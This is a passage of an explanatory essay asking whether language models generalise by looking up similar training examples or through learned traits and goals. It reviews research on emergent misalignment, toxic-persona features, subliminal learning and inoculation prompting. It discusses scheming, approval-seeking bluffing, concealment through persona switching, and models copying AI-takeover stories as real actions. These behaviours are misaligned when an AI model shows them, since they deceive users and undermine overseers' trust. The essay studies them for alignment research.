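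*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds the lookup into the model instead. Its design, PRISM, is an ordinary transformer up to its last layer. It then compares the final activations with a bank of learned *prototypes* (16,384 in one version) and selects the most similar ones, up to 32 at a time. To make a prediction, it adds up one contribution from each selected prototype and a remainder for whatever they miss.

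One of their smaller models had to complete a sentence about fixing something broken "with a little". One prototype, associated with set phrases, raised the probability of "bit". Another, associated with practical action, raised the probability of "help", and a third raised that of "love" and "care". We can look up the training passages closest to each prototype.

A prototype is the centre of a cluster of similar passages rather than a stored passage. Ley and colleagues chose this design because a stored passage has only one next token, while many may be reasonable. Their training objective favoured prototypes that stayed close to real activations. In a test on simple children's stories, the loss was 1.25. Removing the prototypes' contribution raised it by about 8, and removing the remainder raised it by 0.64. So the model's predictions depend mostly on the prototypes, at least on easy text.

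The table compares PRISM with ordinary models of the same size. Accuracy is the average over seven standard tests, and the training text came from two collections of web pages.

| Model and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million weights, 10 billion tokens (first collection) | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
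| 760 million weights, 10 billion tokens (first collection) | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion weights, 10 billion tokens (first collection) | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion weights, 10 billion tokens (second collection) | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

On the first collection, the gap nearly closes at the largest size, but Ley and colleagues also changed the number of prototypes for that model, so size may not be the reason. On the second collection, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's result with 10 billion. PRISM adds little computation per token, since its largest model trains at about 97% of the ordinary speed.

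In return, PRISM makes it faster to trace predictions to training data. On the 124-million-weight model, it ranked training passages by their influence about 470 times faster than a standard gradient method. The two rankings overlapped substantially, though the gradient method is itself only an approximation. Ley and colleagues also report that switching off selected prototypes can remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining.

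They also tried adding prototypes to a model that was already trained. Its predictions got only slightly worse, but the prototypes stayed much farther from real training passages. On a scale where 1 means that every prototype has a passage right beside it, the best attempt scored 0.47, compared with 0.99 for a model trained with prototypes from the start. This is mild evidence that ordinary training doesn't already organise a model's final activations around clusters of examples.

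### Where the work is done

None of these networks, once fully trained, is well described as copying whole training examples by a simple similarity measure. The convolutional image generator comes closest, because its outputs fit a lookup of small patches. In the other networks, a lookup table fits the parts of a task that have no pattern, or text that repeats so often that every good method would give the same answer as the table. Where the data follow a rule, as in modular addition, the network may memorise examples first and later stop using the memorised table.

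The lookups that work best on new inputs owe much of their generalisation to their similarity measure. In the image generators, this measure is simple enough to write down and may follow from the statistics of photographs. In the nearest-neighbour language model and PRISM, the measure comes from a trained network and is as hard to explain as that network.

The same model can also handle different inputs in different ways. A language model may reproduce a licence notice from memory, recall an athlete's sport from what amounts to a table, and continue an unfamiliar sentence using patterns from thousands of other sentences. We therefore have to ask whether a model works by lookup separately for each behaviour.

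## If a model worked by lookup, what would follow for alignment?

Suppose we knew that when a chatbot can't answer a question, it finds the most similar examples in its training data and copies what they do, whether that is admitting it doesn't know or bluffing. Some of the examples come from its first training, on text from the web, where people often bluff. Others come from alignment training, for which the developers wrote answers that admit to not knowing. This would be enough to work out how the chatbot should behave on new questions, and how it would differ from a model that alignment training had given an honest character or a goal.

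### Alignment training as added examples

If a model works by lookup, alignment training adds examples to its store and leaves the old ones in place. For a given question, let *A* be the total similarity of the examples that admit ignorance, and *B* the total similarity of the examples that bluff. The blended lookup then gives

$$P(\text{admits ignorance})=\frac{A}{A+B}$$

Suppose a user asks about the side effects of a rare drug, and the older examples of bluffing have a total similarity of 10 to this question. The developers have added fifty examples of admitting uncertainty. If those are also about medicine and have a similarity of 0.5 each, they add up to 25, and the model admits uncertainty with a probability of 25/35, or 71%. If they are about history and have a similarity of only 0.05 each, they add up to 2.5, and the probability is 2.5/12.5, or 20%. A program that always picked the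 more likely response would admit uncertainty every time in the first case and never in the second, even though the developers added fifty examples in both.

To raise the probability to 99%, *A* must be 99 times as large as *B*, or 990. That takes 1,980 examples with a similarity of 0.5, or 19,800 with a similarity of 0.05. Similarity can also fall quickly with distance. With the bell-shaped kernel from the weather example, stored examples that have a similarity of 0.5 at one distance have a similarity of 0.06 at twice that distance and 0.002 at three times. Fifty examples at three times the distance add up to only 0.1, so the model would output an admission of ignorance about 1% of the time.

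Developers also train models on ratings, which penalise bad answers and reward good ones. In a lookup, we can treat a penalty as reducing the weight of the stored examples near the penalised answer. If penalties cut the weight of the medical bluffs from 10 to 5, the 71% rises to 25/30, or 83%. Bluffs about law keep their full weight because they are far from the penalised answers.

The new examples also affect questions the model could have answered. Suppose a question about what aspirin is for has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the fifty new medical examples, which adds up to 10, and the similarities to stored passages with the right answer add up to 30. The model will then output "I don't know" a quarter of the time. To avoid this, the similarity measure has to separate questions the stored passages can answer from those they can't, perhaps by including how well the closest passages agree.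 An obscure question about history would then be close to an obscure question about medicine, and fifty medical examples might be enough for both subjects. So how far alignment training carries over depends on the similarity measure as much as on the number of examples.

### What lookup predicts

If a model worked by lookup, we would expect it to behave well on questions close to many of its alignment examples. A high average score can hide failures on the few questions far from those examples.

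When an input is far from the alignment examples, a lookup model would return to the habits of its pretraining, because only the older text is nearby. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a harmless example from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Given the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, the model continued the text as if it were part of a programming notebook file. A lookup model might well do this, since the alignment examples are all conversations. But the paper also reports that an earlier Claude model changes the subject when it has to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax, again without conversation markers. Lookup could explain this only if the similarity measure placed the list close to stored refusals despite the difference in format.

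If a model worked by lookup, we could also trace its failures to particular training data. Suppose the model bluffs about the rare drug because the similarities of the bluffs in its data total 10, while those of the admissions total 2.5. Twenty forum posts, each with a similarity of 0.4, contribute 8 of the 10. Removing them would leave 2, and the probability of an honest answer would rise from 20% to 2.5/4.5, or 56%. Adding twenty admissions, each with a similarity of 0.5, would have the same effect, since 12.5/22.5 is also 56%. If neither change makes much difference, either we have the wrong similarity measure or the model doesn't work by lookup.

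A related argument relies on gradients instead of stored passages. In the neural tangent kernel picture, training on one example shifts the answers to similar inputs in a similar way. Most of a language model's abilities come from imitating what people wrote in particular circumstances, so in a new situation the model should mostly do what people did in similar ones. On this argument, developers get a good deal of alignment without extra work, because they needn't worry that the model will seize power in situations where people wouldn't. The drawback is that imitation keeps the model at roughly human level.

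This argument depends on the examples coming from human text. When developers reward a model for solving problems, they reinforce answers the model produced itself, and people may never have written anything like them. The supposed limit on ability is also doubtful, because a model could imitate people at every step and still combine the steps in a way no person has.

### The trait and goal accounts

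Marks and colleagues begin with three ways to think of an AI assistant. It could be a shallow system that matches its input to training data, an alien mind with learned goals, or something like a digital human. The first is close to the lookup account, although a lookup with a sophisticated similarity measure need not be shallow.

Marks and colleagues defend a version of the third, which is the most developed form of the trait account. A language model has to represent the beliefs, aims and temperament of a person or fictional character to predict what they will write next. So the model learns to represent many characters in its initial training, and alignment training refines one of them, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the answer it contains, and they expect the Assistant to become more like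 that character.

In the strictest version of this view, training works like updating on evidence, and we can compare it with lookup. Suppose the model starts with a 20% probability that the Assistant is candid and an 80% probability that it is a bluffer. When it can't answer a question, a candid character says so 90% of the time and a bluffer 30% of the time. Each training example in which the Assistant admits its ignorance is then three times as likely if the Assistant is candid. Five examples multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, from 1:4 to about 61:1. The model now admits its ignorance 89% of the time, up from 42%. The calculation doesn't depend on the subject of the question, so five medical examples improve its answers about history just as much. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong, but weaker versions also predict effects on unrelated subjects.

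According to the goal account, training gives the model an aim, and the model behaves well as long as this serves the aim. Marks and colleagues describe an extreme form in which the underlying network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could drop the act in a situation far from its training. They see little sign of this in current models, but they point out that networks with random starting weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by trial and error, without human games to imitate, so training can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch. They expect that much more training by reward would give models more opportunity to acquire goals this way.

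The goal account makes predictions only if we say what the goal is. One plausible goal for a model trained on people's ratings is approval. Such a model would admit its ignorance when the user could easily catch a bluff, and bluff when the user couldn't. We can then compare the three accounts on four kinds of question that the model can't answer:

| Type of question | Lookup | Honest character | Goal of approval |
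|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the alignment examples, easy to check | Usually admits it | Admits it | Admits it |
| Close to the alignment examples, hard to check | Usually admits it | Admits it | Bluffs |
| Far from the alignment examples, easy to check | Usually bluffs | Admits it | Admits it |
| Far from the alignment examples, hard to check | Usually bluffs | Admits it | Bluffs |

All three accounts agree on the first row, where most ordinary testing happens. In each of the other rows, one account disagrees with the other two, so a researcher would need questions of all these kinds. The researcher would also have to fix the similarity measure beforehand, as with any lookup claim.

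Marks and colleagues give another case in which the accounts make different predictions. Developers often give a chatbot confidential instructions, and could train it to answer questions about them either by denying that it knows of any or by saying that it can't share them. Neither reply reveals the instructions, but only the denial is a lie. The trait account predicts that training on the denial will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Under lookup, the same training should lead to false denials in response to similar questions and have almost no effect on, say, the model's honesty about a mistake in its arithmetic. An approval-seeking model should lie more wherever it expects a lie to get a good rating.

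### How far would a lookup finding reassure us?

Researchers who take the goal account seriously worry most about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well when observed while pursuing a hidden aim. If we found that a model worked by lookup, scheming would seem much less likely. If the model bluffed about both medicine and law, two separate groups of stored examples would cause the bluffs, and no purpose would connect them. The model might still do harm, but it wouldn't be honest about small things in order to win trust for a more important lie.

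A lookup model would also be easier to audit. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shape a model's internal structure and how it generalises. In a lookup model, this relationship would be as direct as possible. Developers could list the situations that concern them, calculate each one's total similarity to the good training examples and to the bad ones, and add or remove data where the balance was wrong.

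Other kinds of explanation might not offer this. In the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues, one participant doubted that even a complete explanation could rule out scheming. The explanation might be a huge program, and even if we understood every part, the parts could interact in an unforeseen way that amounted to scheming. The participant made an exception for a program with a very clean internal organisation, but thought such a program very unlikely. A lookup is about as cleanly organised as a program can be, at least for a single answer.

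However, finding that a model worked by lookup would be evidence against it having good aims as well as bad ones. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that if we saw in detail how language models produce their outputs, we would find "all sorts of coincidences and hacks", and nothing close to caring about the target we had set. Copying a stored refusal would fit that description. We would have less reason to fear that the model was secretly working against us, but also less reason to expect good behaviour in situations for which nobody had written an example.

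### The store contains schemers

The training text includes novels about con artists, court reports of fraud and histories of coups. A model that copies from these can deceive someone without having a purpose of its own, and the deception may do the victim just as much harm.

One commenter on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues noted that a model has to represent skilful liars to predict human text, and might then start using the same mechanism itself. The commenter suggested activating this mechanism with text about such liars, finding where it is in the network and tracing its influence. With a lookup model, we could also search the store for passages about schemers and calculate which queries are close to them.

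Marks and colleagues report a case that looks like copying of this kind. They asked Claude Opus 4 how it differs from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, with words about not revealing a secret goal. The model said the goal was making paperclips and planned to keep the conversation away from it. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded this goal. If the model worked by lookup, the opening words would have brought the query close to stories about AI takeover. This did no harm in a conversation, but a model that can send emails or move money might copy the next step of such a story as a real action.

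The danger may also increase during a conversation, because the query is the whole text so far. Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model is continuing a story in which a genuinely helpful assistant later becomes corrupt. Suppose that early in a conversation, stories of betrayal have a total similarity of 0.1 to the text and examples of steady helpfulness have 10, so the chance of copying a betrayal is 1%. After many friendly exchanges, the text might resemble the middle of many such stories. If their total rises to 5 while the other stays at 10, the chance becomes 33%. Single-question tests would not reveal this increase.

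Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories in which AI systems behave admirably to the training data, because they think such stories give the Assistant a better role model. If the model worked by lookup, the stories would help only in situations similar to their plots, so developers would need to cover many more plots.

### An aim inside the similarity measure

The claim that a lookup model has no hidden aim depends on its similarity measure being simple. Suppose instead that two situations count as close when the same kind of reply would win the most approval in both. If the store contains both frank admissions and skilful bluffs, the closest examples will be admissions when the user can check the answer and bluffs when the user can't. This model always copies its nearest neighbours, yet it behaves exactly like the approval-seeking model in the table.

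We could list the neighbours behind each bluff and find nothing suspicious, since the aim would be in the similarity measure that selected them. A measure that counts shared words could hardly contain such an aim, because it can't compute what a user is able to check. A measure based on a trained network's activations might, and the nearest-neighbour language models described earlier use such measures. To be reassured by the lookup finding, we would therefore have to interpret the similarity measure, and we would face all the difficulties that lookup had seemed to let us avoid.

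A fairly simple selection rule can produce deception. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the answer, and Alice never gets the question, so neither character lies. But the model as a whole conceals something it could have told the user. The switch could be a lookup that compares the question with stored questions about the Olympics. An auditor who examined the characters one at a time would find both of them honest.

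### A table with eight entries

So far we have treated each response as the result of a single lookup, but a language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Even a very simple table can produce complicated results when it is applied repeatedly to its own output.

The best-known example is *Rule 110*. It works on a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, all the cells change at once, and each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours:

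| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 110 is a plain lookup table with an entry for every possible case. It is named after the table's bottom row, which is 110 in binary. If we start with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, six neighbouring cells go through the values 000001, 000011, 000111, 001101, 011111 and 110001. The row of cells soon contains patterns that are hard to predict from the table.

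In 1985 Stephen Wolfram conjectured that Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given the right starting row. Matthew Cook proved this in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Wolfram Science's *The Significance of Universality in Rule 110* explains that, until then, the only familiar systems with this ability had been practical computers and programming languages. These are fairly complicated, so people had assumed that the ability required complicated underlying rules.

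*A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a recipe for building the starting row from any *Turing machine*, a standard mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions. The recipe first translates the machine into a simpler system that imitates it using a string of Ys and Ns and a fixed list of other strings. At each step, the system removes the first letter of its string and takes the next item on the list. If the letter was Y, it adds that item to the end of its string, and if it was N, it adds nothing. For example, with the list "NY", "Y" and the starting string "YN", the first step removes Y and adds "NY", giving "NNY", and the second removes N, leaving "NY".

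The last part of the recipe turns this system into cells. Under Rule 110, certain small patterns travel along the row at constant speeds and change when they collide. Cook arranges them so that the collisions carry out the removing and adding. The middle of the starting row holds the string, and a pattern that repeats endlessly to the right holds the list. The construction also needs a repeating pattern on the left. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that the whole process takes only polynomially more steps than the Turing machine. Researchers originally thought the increase would be exponential, which would have made the process useless for all but tiny computations.

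Cook's starting row eventually produces a particular sequence of fourteen digits if and only if the Turing machine stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no general method can tell whether those fourteen digits will ever appear, even though we can read the whole table in a few seconds. Similarly, an auditor might know every entry in a model's store and still be unable to work out what the model will do after many steps.

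Rule 110 does all this only because someone has written a program into the starting row, and the proof doesn't show what usually happens. But a language model also starts from text that someone else supplies, and during a long task it adds a great deal of its own.

### A model that reads its own reasoning

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) made the connection with language models precise in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. They first proved that if a model reads a fixed number of tokens and always gives the same output for the same input, we can replace it with a table with one entry for each possible input. For a real model, this table would be far too large to write down, like the list in Ned Block's conversation machine.

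Schuurmans and colleagues then constructed a much smaller table, with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols, that can carry out any computation. Each step looks up the first two symbols of a text, adds one or two symbols to the end and deletes the first symbol. They wrote a single set of instructions with which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly, and concluded that the model, with these instructions, is a general-purpose computer. Unlike in an ordinary conversation, the model reads a short window that moves along a text of unlimited length, and its output is added to the end of that text.

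Even a very weak model can do more when it reads back its own output. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, studied models that choose each token by adding up fixed weights for the tokens before it. In a single step, such a model can't tell whether exactly one of two digits is a 1. But if its training text includes the intermediate steps, it can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently.

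We can see why from parity, the task on which lookup by bit-by-bit distance got every new string wrong. Let the model go through the string one digit at a time and write down whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. It then needs only four stored cases:

| Ones so far | Next digit | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

For 1011, the model starts from "even" and writes "odd", "odd", "even", "odd", and the last word is the right answer. As long as it keeps track of which digit it is on, it can handle a string of any length, including strings unlike any in its training data.

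The drawback is a longer text. Malach measures the length by the number of intermediate tokens a task requires, and shows that, for parity, a more powerful predictor can use fewer. In an experiment, a network with 775 million weights and no attention learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from worked steps, and did so about as well as a transformer with 7 billion weights.

Planning could arise in the same way. Books, reports and forums contain many examples of people listing their options, estimating what each would lead to, comparing the results and choosing one. A model could copy each of these steps from a different source, read back what it had written, and end up with a plan that nobody had written before. If the model writes early on that the aim is to keep the company's largest customer, that line becomes part of the query for every later lookup. The aim then influences later decisions,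 although neither the store nor the similarity measure contains it. This weakens the earlier argument that a lookup model has no aim connecting its answers.

Such an aim would at least be written down where people could read it. A model that copies its steps from human text should also write them in a form people understand. That could change if developers reward only the final result, because this may reinforce steps that help the model but make no sense to a reader. Marks and colleagues consider it an open question whether models will develop a private language for their reasoning.

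Long chains of lookups are also fragile. The proofs assume a table that never makes a mistake, while a blended lookup sometimes copies the wrong neighbour. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single error ruins the result, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. But people also write about checking their work and correcting mistakes, and a model could copy those steps. An auditor would therefore have to examine the model's store and similarity measure, and also run it on long tasks and read what it writes.

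## Do the observed effects of alignment training fit lookup?

Researchers have mostly studied how alignment training generalises by training a well-behaved chatbot on a narrow set of bad answers and looking for bad behaviour elsewhere, because a new fault is easier to notice than a slight increase in politeness. We can compare the results with three accounts. Under lookup by *surface similarity*, two texts are close if they share words or subjects. Under lookup by *learned similarity*, they are close if they produce similar activations or gradients in the model, which can happen even when the texts look very different. Under the trait account, training changes a general disposition.

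### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests. The training answers contained code with security holes that the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

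Lookup by surface similarity predicts no such change, since a question about making money doesn't resemble a Python exercise. Lookup by learned similarity could match the two, for instance if the model represents both as chances to harm the user. But this explains only which examples the model finds. The answers stored with those examples are programs, and copying a program doesn't produce praise for Nazis. The model would have to copy from text it saw in earlier training, and the new training would have to raise the weight of every stored passage in which someone means harm, which would be hard to distinguish from a change in the model's character.

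Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. The trait account predicts this difference, because secretly adding a security hole to someone's program suggests malice, while supplying one for a lesson does not. Surface similarity predicts no broad effect from either dataset.

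Dubiński and colleagues then found that the second group of models was less harmless than it seemed. They trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom version and asked it the usual test questions. Almost none of its answers were misaligned. When they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% were. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. (GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.)

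They found the same pattern when they mixed bad examples with good ones. In one experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. An instruction to format the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 25%.

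Lookup explains well *when* these models misbehave, since the cues bring a question closer to the bad examples. It doesn't explain *what* they do, because their answers are more extreme than anything in the training data and often on other subjects. The strict version of the trait account explains what they do but not when, because if a model had one character in all conversations, formatting shouldn't matter.

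A looser version of the trait account fits both facts. Suppose training shifts probability between two hypotheses, "the Assistant is always malicious" and "the Assistant is malicious when the conversation looks like coding", and the first starts ten times as probable. If each harmless chat example is twice as likely under the second, ten of them change the odds from 10:1 to 10:1,024, or about 1:100. A few harmless chats would then remove the malicious behaviour from ordinary conversation but not from coding. Dubiński and colleagues similarly suggest that models learn conditional personas.

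However, one of their results doesn't fit a purely local effect of either kind. They took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 good conversations. With the Python instruction, it then gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, which is ten times the rate without the instruction but far below the 25% from the mixture. If training only added examples to a store, the good conversations should have left most of the coding fault untouched.

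### A villain inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code. Training on bad advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, also made the model broadly malicious. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers had the same effect, and that model's written reasoning sometimes described it as having a "bad boy persona".

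They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries to compare activations before and after the training. From the 1,000 entries whose activation rose most, they selected the ten that best controlled misalignment. The strongest of these activated mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they labelled it "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models suppressed such answers.

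This is good evidence that the entry affects behaviour in many situations at once, as the trait account predicts. But a "toxic persona" entry, like the French detector, could be part of a similarity score and bring stored passages about villains closer to the query. Strengthening it would then make the model copy villains more often, so the steering results fit both accounts.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar entries in four openly available models. In one model, strengthening a single entry made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after training on bad advice. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the entries most, and found stories of villains and domination. Training the models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but training them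 on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

If a model copied villains from any passage with the right content, adding more villains should have made it worse. The result therefore counts against a lookup that ignores format. It is consistent with a lookup that places conversations close to other conversations. It is also consistent with the trait account, since a novel about a tyrant provides little evidence about a chatbot's character.

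Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment by giving the model trained on insecure code 35 more training steps, each with four examples of correct answers. Training on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. Surface similarity can't explain why health advice should improve answers about politics or money. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The tendency to write insecure code therefore depended on the subject of the retraining, as it would under lookup, while the general misalignment mostly did not.

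These experiments may overstate how widely the effects of ordinary alignment training spread. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that narrow training shifts a model's activations even on the first few words of unrelated web pages. Adding that shift to the model's activations produces text that resembles the training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice brings up stocks when someone asks for a joke. Lookup predicts no change on text so far from the new examples, but a constant bias towards one subject doesn't amount to much of a character either. The researchers suspect overfitting, because mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the shift, and they warn against treating such models as stand-ins for normally trained chatbots.

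### Owls in the numbers

In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, *subliminal learning*. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarises the set-up. A *teacher* model receives the instruction "You love owls" and continues short sequences of numbers. A *student*, starting as a copy of the same underlying model, trains only on those sequences. The student then names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

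A list of numbers and a question about animals are not similar in subject or meaning, so lookup by either kind of similarity can't explain this result. The trait account explains it little better if it treats training examples as evidence about a character. If the numbers somehow suggested a character who loves owls, any capable model should be able to infer this, but Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights.

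The explanation they offered lies in the gradients. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short version of it. Let *d* be the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired the preference, and *ε* the distance they moved. If the student's training changes its weights by *δ*, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

$$\sum_j \delta_j^2-2\varepsilon\sum_j \delta_j d_j$$

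For a small enough step, the student moves closer to the teacher whenever the second sum is positive. Training on the teacher's outputs tends to make it so. Let *εr*ᵢ be the amount by which the teacher's output on number prompt *x*ᵢ differs from the student's, with *ε* small. With a squared-error loss and a step size *η*, one step of gradient descent gives

$$\delta_j=\eta\varepsilon\sum_i r_i\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j},\qquad r_i=\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_j}d_j,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_j\delta_j d_j=\eta\varepsilon\sum_i r_i^2$$

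A sum of squares can't be negative, so imitating the teacher never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's direction, whatever the prompts are about.

A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how the student can acquire the teacher's preference. Let the model's score for "owl" be 3*a* + *b* and its score on a number task be *a* + 2*b*, with both weights starting at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights to (0.3, 0.1), which raises its owl score to 1 and, as a side effect, its number score to 0.5. The student also starts at zero and trains only to match the teacher's number score. Its weights move in the direction (1, 2), because that is how the number score depends on them, and stop at (0.1, 0.2). This raises its owl score to 0.5, half the teacher's.

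A different model could have the owl score 2*a* − *b*. Matching the same number score again moves the weights to (0.1, 0.2), but the owl score stays at zero. The tangent kernel measures whether the number task and the owl question depend on the weights in similar ways, which determines whether training on one changes the score on the other.

This doesn't make the student a nearest-neighbour lookup, because its nearest stored examples are lists of numbers, and copying them would produce more numbers. Domingos's formula applies to the student, but it also applies to almost any other trained network.

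More recent work shows that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the experiment with small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, while varying what teacher and student had in common. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

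| Teacher and student | Students that favoured the animal more than every control did | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
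| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The percentages in the lower rows are far above chance. But some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models appeared only after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers drawn to match how often the teacher began a sequence with each number. In Pythia models, 40–92% of the effect remained, compared with only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. If frequencies alone can transmit a preference, two models that learned from similar text may share some associations between numbers and animals, which would explain why some of the preference passes between them.

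*Subliminal Steering* (2026) recounts another explanation, which revives the trait account in a different form. On this view, telling the teacher to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to its activations, and training the student on the teacher's numbers installs that direction in the student. A direction that acts on every input is a general disposition, even if a simple one. The two explanations are compatible, since similar gradients could be why the direction gets installed.

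### Instructions that limit what carries over

The classroom version of the insecure code suggests a way to control what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In their simplest experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

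A lookup with a single similarity score for each example can't do this. Suppose the new examples have a total similarity of 10 to a test question, and the older ones, in ordinary English, have 5. The model should then answer in capitalised Spanish 67% of the time. If the instruction added to the new examples makes them less similar to a question without it, and their total drops to 2, the figure falls to 29%. Spanish and capitals both become less frequent, because they come from the same stored answers. To separate them, the model would need one similarity measure for choosing the language and another for choosing whether to capitalise.

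Tan and colleagues ran two further tests that distinguish the accounts. In one, they compared an instruction that described the fault in the insecure code with a *placebo* of similar wording that didn't mention it. In the other, they taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and another, Bob, writes in Spanish. They could then use an instruction that elicits a habit only if the model knows about these characters.

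| Instruction added during training | Lookup by surface similarity | Lookup by learned similarity | Trait account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You always speak in Spanish" | Both habits weaken | Both habits weaken, if each example has one score | Only the Spanish weakens | Mainly the Spanish weakened |
| Placebo about writing code | Works as well as the real instruction | Could go either way | Doesn't work | Didn't work |
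| An instruction that relies on the invented characters | Works equally well before and after the model learns about them | Could work only afterwards | Works only afterwards | Worked only afterwards |

The last two rows rule out surface similarity as an explanation of how the method works. The placebo is worded much like the real instruction, and the instruction about the invented characters uses the same words before and after. The method's effect depends instead on whether the instruction already makes the model behave in the unwanted way.

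Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits the gradient formula, in which an example's effect is proportional to its remaining error. If the instruction already makes the model write Spanish, little error remains in the choice of language, but the error in using capital letters remains. The trait account makes the same prediction for a different reason, which is that someone who speaks Spanish on request hasn't revealed a general preference for it.

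Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, report a result that fits the gradient version. In one case from a small experiment on traits such as playfulness and brevity, the instruction elicited more of a trait than the training answers contained, and training then had a negative effect on that trait. In the gradient version, this happens because the error changes sign and pushes the model the other way. Ordinary lookup can't produce this effect, because a stored example can't count against its own answer.

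### What brings the behaviour back

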